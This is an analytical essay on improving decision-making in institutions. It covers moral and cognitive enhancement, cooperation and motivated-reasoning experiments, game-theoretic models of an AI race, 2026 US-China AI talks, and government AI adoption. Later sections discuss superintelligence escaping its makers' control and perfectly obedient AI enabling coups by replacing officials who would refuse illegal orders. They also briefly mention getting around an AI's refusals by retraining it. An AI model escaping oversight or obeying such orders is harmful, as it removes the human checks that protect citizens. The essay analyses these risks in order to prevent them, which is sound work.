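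What people reason about also matters. Aird and Shovelain treat intelligence and benevolence as separate qualities, but the ways they list to increase benevolence include research in moral philosophy and materials that help people weigh ethical arguments. Harris's argument is about education as a whole. A course that teaches officials to assign probabilities to events gives them practice in judging what will happen, but much less in judging what they ought to want. Even if Harris is right about education, his argument only weakly supports such a course.

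The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Persson and Savulescu say they want both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because finding a safe way to improve people's morals will take a great deal of science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, use this point against the original proposal, since holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back moral enhancement. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, question whether the two are separate. They argue that a longer attention span, which seems morally neutral, can improve moral behavior. This is presumably because a person has to notice that someone needs help before helping.

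Harris reports in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that Persson and Savulescu had begun to distinguish between improving people's morality and merely making them more motivated to be moral. This distinction matters for fanatics, who may already have a very strong desire to do what they think is right. Strengthening that desire without correcting their beliefs would make them more dangerous.

Persson and Savulescu think morality has improved little compared with technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. But they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. Human biology can't have changed enough to explain such a difference. Education may explain part of it, as Harris would expect, and so may courts and police forces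 that punish violence. Persson and Savulescu note that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill many people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Reformers may not be able to give a ministry's officials more empathy, but they can change the consequences of misconduct.

### Smarter groups in a repeated game

If better reasoning improved aims, one might expect more intelligent people to treat each other better. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested how such people behave in games that reward cooperation. The experiments involved 792 people, mainly students at a British university. In the main version, the experimenters gave participants an intelligence test, then invited higher and lower scorers to separate sessions without explaining why.

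Many of the students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each earned 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, each player moved on to a new partner.

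Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80 and 90% among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. A major cause was that lower scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points immediately, but if the partner responded by defecting for the rest of the game, they lost 23 points in every later round, for an average total of 69. Psychologists call this kind of lapse, in which people know a rule but fail to apply it, goal neglect.

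The higher scorers didn't seem to be kinder. Afterwards they were no more likely than the others to say that they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, and they punished defectors at least as often. When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one unusual session. A rough calculation from the payoffs suggests why. It assumes that some players always defect, while the rest cooperate until their partner defects. Joining the cooperators then earns more than always defecting if they make up more than about 16% of players when games last four rounds on average, or more than about 38% when games last two. In a third game, where nobody could gain by breaking a successful agreement, the two groups did equally well.

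Proto and colleagues also grouped some students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. It is perhaps the closest thing in the experiment to good aims. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10% more at the start, but most of the difference disappeared as the less agreeable groups learned that cooperating benefited them. So when people expect to keep dealing with each other, reasoning can affect their behavior in much the same way as good will, and for longer.

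This is encouraging for two ministries that have to share a river for decades, but much less so for anyone outside the agreement. For example, the secret police of two neighboring dictatorships might each be tempted to keep the other's exiles as bargaining chips, and with more foresight they might learn to hand them over reliably. Cooperation in the experiment had no such victims, so the results can't show whether intelligence makes people more considerate toward those who can't retaliate.

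Differences in ability can also hinder cooperation. When higher and lower scorers played together without knowing each other's scores, cooperation rose over time and the two groups' earnings tended to converge, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others. But *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less. In another game, where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes, the more intelligent sometimes tried to force the one they preferred. A government known for its excellent analysts might have similar trouble cooperating with a less capable neighbor.

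### Good with numbers, loyal to a party

Reasoning could also improve aims by correcting the false beliefs that support bad ones, but only if people apply their skill to evidence they would prefer to reject. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether 1,111 American adults did this. They measured how well each person handled numbers, then presented the results of a fictional experiment and asked what these implied.

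Some participants saw results for a skin cream for rashes. The experimenters chose the figures so that obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Suppose that among people who used the cream, 200 got better and 100 got worse, while among those who didn't, 80 got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of the users improved, compared with 80% of the others, but the cream looks good because 200 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling instead of rashes getting worse or better. The experimenters also swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the correct answer favored the cream or the ban in some versions and counted against it in others.

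People who were good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their side. Their explanation is that one voter's mistaken belief about guns has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who disagrees with their own side can lose friends and standing.

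Later tests have disagreed about the role of skill. Researchers who repeated the experiment with a large online sample reported similar results. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, by contrast, people were more often right when the correct answer suited their politics, but this bias was no stronger among those who were good with numbers. Those people were more accurate whichever side the answer favored. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the result in its title from a large probability sample of Americans, which allows safer conclusions about the whole population. It therefore looks doubtful that skill makes partisans more biased. But even in the more hopeful studies, skilled people are still biased, and their skill doesn't seem to reduce the bias.

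Unlike the voters in these studies, officials can make errors with large consequences. A health minister who misreads vaccine data may face an epidemic. But officials can also lose far more than friends by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, as Chinese officials did when they reported bad harvests. Kahan and colleagues stress that few facts become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. A ministry trained to reason well will probably apply the training honestly to most of its work, and least reliably to the beliefs that justify its harmful aims.

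The experiments on cooperation and on political bias compared people who already differed in ability. They did not train anyone, so they are indirect evidence about the effects of training. A more direct test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of officials and later compare how the two halves treat people outside their own institution.

### Exposure and elections

Institutions can improve in ways individuals can't, because outsiders can inspect them and replace the people in charge. Suppose an official can steal 50,000 from a road-building fund and would lose 200,000 in future pay if caught. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is 20,000, so theft pays. If the ministry publishes its contracts and the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss is 60,000, and theft no longer pays. Publishing the contracts helps enforce the ministry's stated aim of building roads, but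 it doesn't change that aim or make the official less greedy.

If a ministry's real aim has become enriching its leaders, openness can change that aim only if courts, voters or someone else can punish them. Otherwise, better accounts may just help a corrupt minister see which subordinates are keeping more than their share. Enforcing a stated aim can also be disastrous if the aim is bad. In wartime Utrecht, an inspector who exposed detectives for taking bribes would have caused more hidden Jews to be deported.

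Some reforms meant only to improve efficiency may also increase openness. Vaintrob suggests that removing redundant bureaucracy from the US government could make its decisions easier for the public to understand, which could lead to better-informed voting and then to better policy. Each step is plausible, though a government can also become more efficient by consulting fewer people and publishing less.

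Election rules can change an institution's aims even when its leaders' motives stay the same. Suppose a mayor cares only about staying in office and has 1 million to spend in a town of 100,000 people. The money could build a clinic worth 30 to each resident, or the mayor could divide it among supporters. If only 2,000 landowners can vote, the mayor needs about 1,000 of them and can offer each 1,000, so paying them is the better way to win. If all adults can vote and the mayor needs 40,000 of them, the same money comes to only 25 each, so building the clinic is better. The town government then serves most of its residents instead of a few, and if aims are what an institution actually pursues, its aims have improved.

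The improvement extends only to people whose votes the mayor needs. If the clinic dumped its waste in a river, a village downstream would gain nothing from the wider franchise. Voters must also be able to tell which policies help them. In their assessment of democracy, Buhl and Barnes rated voters' competence 10 out of 10, even higher than accurate representation. Better reasoning among voters could therefore improve a government's aims even if it did not improve officials' aims. But on subjects that divide the parties, voters who reason well may still believe what their side believes.

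## What better decisions would do to an AI race

In an AI race, states or companies compete to build advanced AI first, and each has a reason to spend less on safety. Many researchers worry that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could escape its makers' control and harm everyone, including the winner. Two governments with good judgment might see this danger and hold back, but either might also work out that its rival won't, and race harder.

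"Better decisions" can mean several things in a race, with different effects. A government could learn more about the danger both sides face, or about how much progress its rival has made. It could get better at making agreements and checking that the other side keeps them. Or it could carry out its existing plans faster. A single AI adviser might help with all four.

### Learning about the danger

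A simple game shows what difference knowing the danger can make. Two states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If there is a catastrophe, neither side gets the prize and each gets −20.

Suppose leaders on both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The table gives the other results and shows what happens if the leaders learn that the risks are really 20% and 30%.

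| What one state can expect | Risks of 10% and 15% | Risks of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 7 | 4 |
| Only its rival races | −2 | −4 |
| Both race | 1.25 | −2.5 |

At the lower risks, each state does better to race whatever the other does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if its rival holds back, and 1.25 rather than −2 if its rival races. Both therefore race and can expect 1.25 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the British students played. At the higher risks, a state does better to hold back if its rival does (6 against 4), but it still does better to race if its rival races (−2.5 against −4). Each state therefore wants to hold back if it is at least 43% confident that the other will.

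Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real contest is of this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that, if they hold, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. War could start for the same reason as in the earlier example of a declining state. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is preferable and achievable.

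The argument is strongest against people who favor racing because they think superintelligence would be very powerful. It is weaker against a leader who expects AI to be very useful but easy to control. Such a leader would still be in the left-hand column of the table. Even leaders who accept the argument need some reason to think the other side accepts it too.

In the game, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma when the risk from a single racer passes about 13%. If the risk is always 1.5 times as high when both race, then once that single-racer risk passes about 29%, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, and neither state needs to trust the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. With the numbers used here, that would happen without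 an agreement only if leaders came to believe the danger was very high.

Teaching only one side about the danger may achieve nothing. If one government learns that the risks are 20% and 30% but its rival still believes the lower figures, the rival still races, so the better-informed government does best to race as well. Both governments have to learn the risks, and each has to know that the other has learned them. This favors published research and joint testing over a confidential briefing for one country's leaders.

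Learning that the risk is lower than feared has the opposite effect. Two governments that believed the higher figures and trusted each other would hold back. If a better forecast convinced them that the true risks were 10% and 15%, both would race. Each government's expected payoff would fall from 6 to 1.25, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 15% (the game assumes that holding back is perfectly safe). More accurate beliefs would leave everyone worse off, so the case for better forecasts in a race depends partly on whether leaders currently underestimate the danger.

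Whether leaders race also depends on whose losses they count. At a risk of 20%, a leader who counted a catastrophe as a loss of less than 10 would race alone even with perfect information. A leader who cared about foreigners and future generations might count it as a loss of 40, and would then prefer to hold back alongside a cautious rival even at a risk of 10%, because racing alone would be worth only 9 − 4 = 5. Changing a government's aims can therefore have the same effect as correcting its estimate of the risk.

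Well-meaning actors still need good estimates, because responsible people will disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome for all of them. If five well-meaning projects each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Halving each project's error rate lowers this to about 23%. The real number of projects may be much larger. A 2020 survey found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them.

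### Learning about the rival

During the Second World War, American scientists did not know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think uncertainty about Germany was partly why speed came before safety (*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, 2023).

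Better intelligence might have slowed that race, but it could speed up another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much of its capability to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner chose. In this model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

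A version with two teams shows why. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning only from 50% to about 55%, which doesn't make up for the new 10% chance of disaster. If both teams know that one is ahead by 0.2, the team behind has nothing to lose, so it is willing to give up safety entirely. The leader must then cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could win with full safety. Averaged over all the possible gaps, the chance of disaster is about 42% when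 both capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when neither team knows either capability.

Enmity greatly affects these figures. If each team thought a safe victory by its rival was half as good as its own, the leader with a gap of 0.2 could double its safety level to 0.4, because the team behind would be less willing to gamble. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

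The best team always wins in this model, which is unrealistic. Emery-Xu and colleagues made luck part of the race. In their model, a team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 1, a team that is level with its rival and cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. When *m* is 10, the same cut raises it to 73%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which makes sense, because a small sacrifice of safety buys more.

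They also found that public knowledge of capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races, as it was in the earlier model. In other races the first is stronger, so making both sides' capabilities public lowers the risk compared with letting each side know only its own.

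Whether governments should learn more about each other's AI programs therefore depends on how predictable AI research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Revealing that two countries are almost level could be dangerous if advanced AI mostly requires more chips and scaling up known methods, but openness looks safer if it depends on ideas that haven't been discovered. Nobody can be sure which is true, and the answer could change during the race.

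People may also react to falling behind more strongly than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in an imaginary AI race. The experimenters ran three versions with different maximum risks to the player, to compare the effect of that risk with the effects of the player's own attitude to risk and position in the race. Falling behind led people to take risks. A report that a rival has pulled ahead could plausibly have a similar effect on a cabinet, although the players weren't heads of government.

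### Agreements that each side can check

Each state in the game had to choose in secret and could not change its choice. A real government can often see what its rival is doing and respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this difference to criticize the view that a race is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always best. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people exaggerate the benefits of winning.

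In the game, the leaders who put the risks at 10% and 15% get 6 from holding back if their rival would then hold back too. If racing has a chance *r* of provoking the rival to race, it is worth 7(1 − *r*) + 1.25*r*, which is less than 6 when *r* is above about 17%. So even leaders who think the danger is fairly low should hold back if their rival has a greater chance than that of noticing and catching up.

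The same calculation applies to cheating on a treaty. Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to make cheating unattractive, and neither side has to change its estimate of the danger or become more generous. Better verification may therefore be the most dependable of the four improvements. But inspectors also learn how advanced each side is, which can be dangerous if the two sides are close.

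AI companies that agree to slow down must also find out in time if a rival breaks the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that could agree to slow down, but whose newest systems stay hidden for some time after they are built. A longer delay lets a company that breaks the agreement build a larger lead before its rivals can respond, which makes breaking it more attractive. A treaty that covered only released products would therefore be weak, and inspectors would need to know what companies were running internally.

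In Forethought's essay on improving the future, William MacAskill is more hopeful that rivals would notice in time. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI research and progress would become extremely fast. MacAskill acknowledges that a country might then be tempted to break a promise to go slowly and try to leap ahead before anyone finds out. But he expects modern spying to make this very hard to hide, so countries would face the same choice repeatedly and could respond to each other. Cooperation is much easier in a repeated game, as the British students discovered. He also thinks most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would not want an economy that doubled every six months, because change that fast could threaten their own positions.

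Some parts of AI development are easier to monitor than others. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year and keep to that limit, after which China might do the same. Satellites can detect new power stations but not better software. MacAskill thinks that software improvements alone might make AI much more capable and that laws to slow them would be hard to enforce. Limits on what is easiest to monitor might therefore miss the most important progress.

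A country that is behind may want something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects their facilities. In the model, such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides would lose by breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

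MacAskill describes a larger bargain, in which China lets the United States develop superintelligence alone in exchange for respect for its sovereignty and a share of the resulting power and wealth. He argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The average gain is the same, but the last fifth would add little to the welfare of a country that was already very rich, while ending up with nothing would be terrible. The obstacle is the commitment problem that Fearon described in wars, because the United States might no longer need to keep its promise once it had superintelligence. MacAskill calls the bargain "a hard ask" and makes it conditional on promises that China could believe and check.

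### Carrying out plans faster

Courses and AI tools can also help a government approve data centers sooner, hire researchers faster or coordinate its agencies. If both sides improve equally, neither gains on the other, but each may have less time to test its systems before reaching a dangerous stage. Suppose this raises the risks in the game from 10% and 15% to 13% and 20%. Racing is still each side's best choice, but the value of the race to each side falls from 1.25 to zero.

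Faster work on safety research, inspections or emergency plans could lower the risk. But general efficiency gains may not go to these areas, because leaders decide where to use them, and in a race they are under pressure to use them to get ahead. Wiblin's doubts about tools that speed everything up therefore apply strongly here. Reformers who want to avoid adding to the danger could work with safety regulators and treaty inspectors, and not on chip procurement.

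### Helping only the side with better aims

Targeted improvement might make an AI race safer by helping the state with better aims to win, provided that state keeps those aims throughout the race and uses its lead carefully. The models give this some support, because a leader in the two-team race who was far enough ahead could choose full safety and still win. MacAskill similarly argues that a country with a large lead could slow down at the crucial time. But a leader could also use its lead to go even faster.

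The rival's response matters just as much. In the earlier game with risks of 20% and 30%, suppose outside help raises one state's chance of winning from 50% to 75% if both race. The weaker state can now expect 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 20 = −4.25 from racing, compared with −4 from holding back, so it holds back. The stronger state then prefers to hold back too, because it gets 6 from doing so and 4 from racing, and the race ends.

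The weaker state might instead fear what the winner would do to it. If it thinks losing is worth −5 instead of 0, holding back while its rival races is worth −8, and racing is worth about −6.9. So it keeps racing, even though it knows the danger and will probably lose. Whether the same help ends the race therefore depends on how threatening the stronger state seems.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use new technologies before learning how to make them safe, reaches similar conclusions. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the weaker one does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. People who want to strengthen a well-meaning state would therefore do well to reassure its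 rival at the same time.

Reformers might also be wrong about which state means well. American and Chinese reformers will each tend to think it is their own, and if both groups help their governments, both sides will speed up. A democracy also may not remain one after winning. Katzke and Futerman list the undermining of liberal democracy as a risk of a race, and MacAskill warns that a single country far ahead of all others could become autocratic once it no longer needed human labor for its economy or army. He prefers a lead shared by several companies or several democracies.

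MacAskill wants to empower responsible actors, with the reservations described earlier. He also wants to use AI to improve humanity's decisions, and would like people to develop some tools sooner, including AI systems for checking facts, forecasting, diplomacy, and advising politicians and companies. He worries about AI that is dangerously persuasive or produces sophisticated arguments for false claims. Still, he guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, and he expects governments especially to be slow to adopt it. An independent agency could help by rating how well different AI models improve their users' beliefs and decisions.

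In a race, his two recommendations can conflict. Empowering responsible actors gives some competitors an advantage over others, whereas an honest AI forecaster could help both sides. The forecaster would do the most good if leaders in Washington and Beijing could ask it the same questions and compare the answers.

MacAskill also hopes that AI advisers will improve their users' aims. An adviser could serve a leader's narrow interests, or it could object when appropriate, as a person of good character would. He compares the second kind to a president's principled advisers, as opposed to cronies. If most leading AI systems objected when appropriate, even a government that wanted only better plans might get some moral advice with them. But a government that disliked the advice could look for a more obedient system or train one, and the governments with the worst aims would have the strongest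 reason to do so.

### Talks between the United States and China

By December 2026 the two leading countries, the United States and China, had started to discuss the danger but had agreed on very little that either could check. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* in late September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Days later, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline.

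Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also used different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents."

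The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks to lead the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods could be especially useful in a trust dilemma. A government may dismiss a rival's warning as a trick to slow it down, but it can run the rival's test on its own model and see the result.

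The incident channel could help both sides learn about the danger, but a country that reports an accident also reveals something about what its AI can do, and may embarrass itself. Each side therefore has a reason to stay silent unless the other is likely to find out anyway. A week after Bessent's speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

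Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Their public positions remained far apart. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

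The most specific commitment concerned weapons. The next day Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought competition over AI would not affect this agreement. That may be right, since neither country wants a computer to start a war by mistake. But a human who approves an AI's recommendation in three seconds is also "involved," and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether that person had considered the recommendation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

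Meanwhile, the United States was trying to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, the restrictions may give American companies more time to be careful. They may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to win and that holding back is too risky. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

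## Helping governments use AI without weakening the checks on them

Few governments have much of the technical skill needed to inspect an AI company or check whether a rival is keeping to a treaty, and AI could supply some of it. But AI could also help a government watch its citizens, or it could replace officials who might have refused an illegal order. Reformers who want governments to use AI well therefore have to choose whether to help the whole government or only the parts that restrain the rest. This is similar to the choice about the forecasting course, but with much more at stake.

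### The danger of falling behind

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US federal government was adopting AI too slowly to cope with the changes ahead. Regulators without better tools might not understand what AI companies and their systems were doing, so the companies would in effect regulate themselves. Groups that used AI well could turn it into profits, lobbying and political power. A government that delayed adoption would probably have to rush it later, perhaps after a crisis.

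Private-sector job listings were already four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen, because agencies have few technical staff, slow procurement, old computer systems and little reason to risk trying something new. Even a constant delay can matter more over time. Suppose private tools double in capability every year and the government is always two years behind. Over three years, private tools go from 4 to 32 and the government's go from 1 to 8. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 3 to 24.

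Rushing is dangerous because it leaves less time for testing. Suppose an agency introduces 20 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault. If the agency has years to test them and finds 90% of the faults, the chance that it misses at least one is about 18%. If it has only months and finds half, the chance is about 64%.

Adoption was also uneven within the government. According to Vaintrob, the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, although it had historically accounted for a minority of federal IT spending. Agencies that might oversee AI companies were buying very little AI.

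Civilian agencies have since adopted AI faster. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute Brookings, counts 710 reported uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the increase, and nearly 60% of the uses whose status is known were still trials or had not started. The gap in AI use between large and small agencies also grew.

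| Average AI uses reported per agency | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (15,000 or more employees) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000 employees) | 4 | 5 |

The Defense Department does not have to report its uses, so these figures can't show whether its share has fallen. But civilian agencies also use AI for coercion as well as services, with law enforcement accounting for 54% of the uses at the Justice Department and 36% at the Department of Homeland Security.

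Safeguards have not kept up. Agencies are supposed to explain how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, but Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of those in operation. The Trump administration also narrowed the category from systems that significantly influence decisions affecting people's rights or safety to those that are the main basis for a decision. Thirty-two uses lost the high-impact label between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department.

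### Ways that adoption can backfire

Vaintrob worried about governments adopting AI too hastily as well as too slowly. Someone who controlled a government's AI systems could influence its decisions or gain access to sensitive data. An agency might use AI for work that AI can't yet do reliably, and automated military systems might escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, which would add to the race described earlier.

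Dependence on suppliers makes the first of these dangers worse. Agencies often build trial systems themselves, but Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the fully operational systems whose developers were known. An agency that can't check a contractor's work has to trust whoever trained the system.

Vaintrob therefore thought it was a mistake to argue over whether the whole government should adopt AI faster or slower. Some measures would make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI before using it. Others would help particular agencies, including those that set technical standards, defend computer networks and control exports. In case adoption stayed slow anyway, Vaintrob recommended setting up independent auditors outside the government and teams of experts who could join it in an emergency.

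These recommendations may seem surprising because Vaintrob had warned in 2021 that better decisions make a harmful institution more harmful. One reader similarly objected that governments often work against their own people. Vaintrob shared the worry but thought that having almost no effective government in the United States would be worse. The 2021 formula leaves out what other people would do with an institution's power if the institution became too weak to use it.

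The same reader thought a lack of willingness, rather than of competence, prevented good AI regulation, since SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, had seemed competent enough. On this view, giving officials AI could even make regulation less likely, because they would come to depend on the products they were supposed to restrict. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both willingness and competence, and that companies would find it even easier to influence officials with no expertise of their own. Another reader suggested that people might be more willing to let a government regulate AI if it had a better record of competence. That could be true, but public trust may change much more slowly than AI.

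Readers also questioned the claim that gradual adoption is safer, because it rested on reasoning and not on a comparison of agencies that had adopted technology quickly with those that had adopted it slowly. Some doubted that the work was a priority, since many people already try to make government more efficient. Vaintrob answered that few of them expect AI to transform the world soon, and that preparing for such a change requires different work. This answer is reasonable for an office that tests AI models but weaker for one that wants to process passports faster.

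### Slow offices and disobedient officers

Making government more efficient with AI could also weaken the checks on it, a risk that Vaintrob's article mostly leaves aside. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) points out that leaders have always needed the cooperation of many people. Bureaucracies are slow, and officials and soldiers sometimes refuse or delay orders that are clearly illegal or undemocratic. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Replacing officials and soldiers with AI could remove both the slowness and the refusals.

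Suppose a leader wants to search the financial records of 100,000 political opponents for something to prosecute, and each search takes 40 hours. That is 4 million hours of work, or a year's work for about 2,000 people, some of whom would probably object or tell a journalist. With AI, a few loyal officials might be able to do it in a week. Slow manual work also delays pensions and medical supplies, so speeding up a government office can help citizens in ordinary times, but it can also make it easier for a vindictive leader to persecute them.

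The effect on refusals can be just as large. Suppose an illegal plan needs the cooperation of ten officers, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the officers, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%.

In the extreme case, a commander could use military AI systems to seize control of a country. Coups have usually required many people to take part, or at least to stand aside, and AI systems that follow orders would reduce that number. Forethought also worries about slower changes, in which elections and courts continue but a leader needs less and less cooperation from other people. Police departments in China that bought AI hired fewer officers, which may be a small example of this change.

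Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend. Success would prevent some disasters but not a coup, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a general who wanted to overthrow the government. Forethought considers AI-assisted coups about as important a danger as AI pursuing its own goals, and says that far fewer people are working to prevent them.

In the earlier model of abuses by officials, the effect of such an AI depends heavily on who commands it. A perfectly obedient AI would give a ruler complete control, so abuses would fall to 20 under the restrained ruler and rise to 1,000 under the murderous one.

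AI could also be a stronger check than people. If the system that replaced the eight officers reliably refused illegal orders, the plan would always fail. But copies of one system tend to make the same decision, so a leader who got around one refusal, for example by having the system retrained, would get around all eight. It therefore matters a great deal who decides what the system refuses to do.

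### Anthropic and the Department of War

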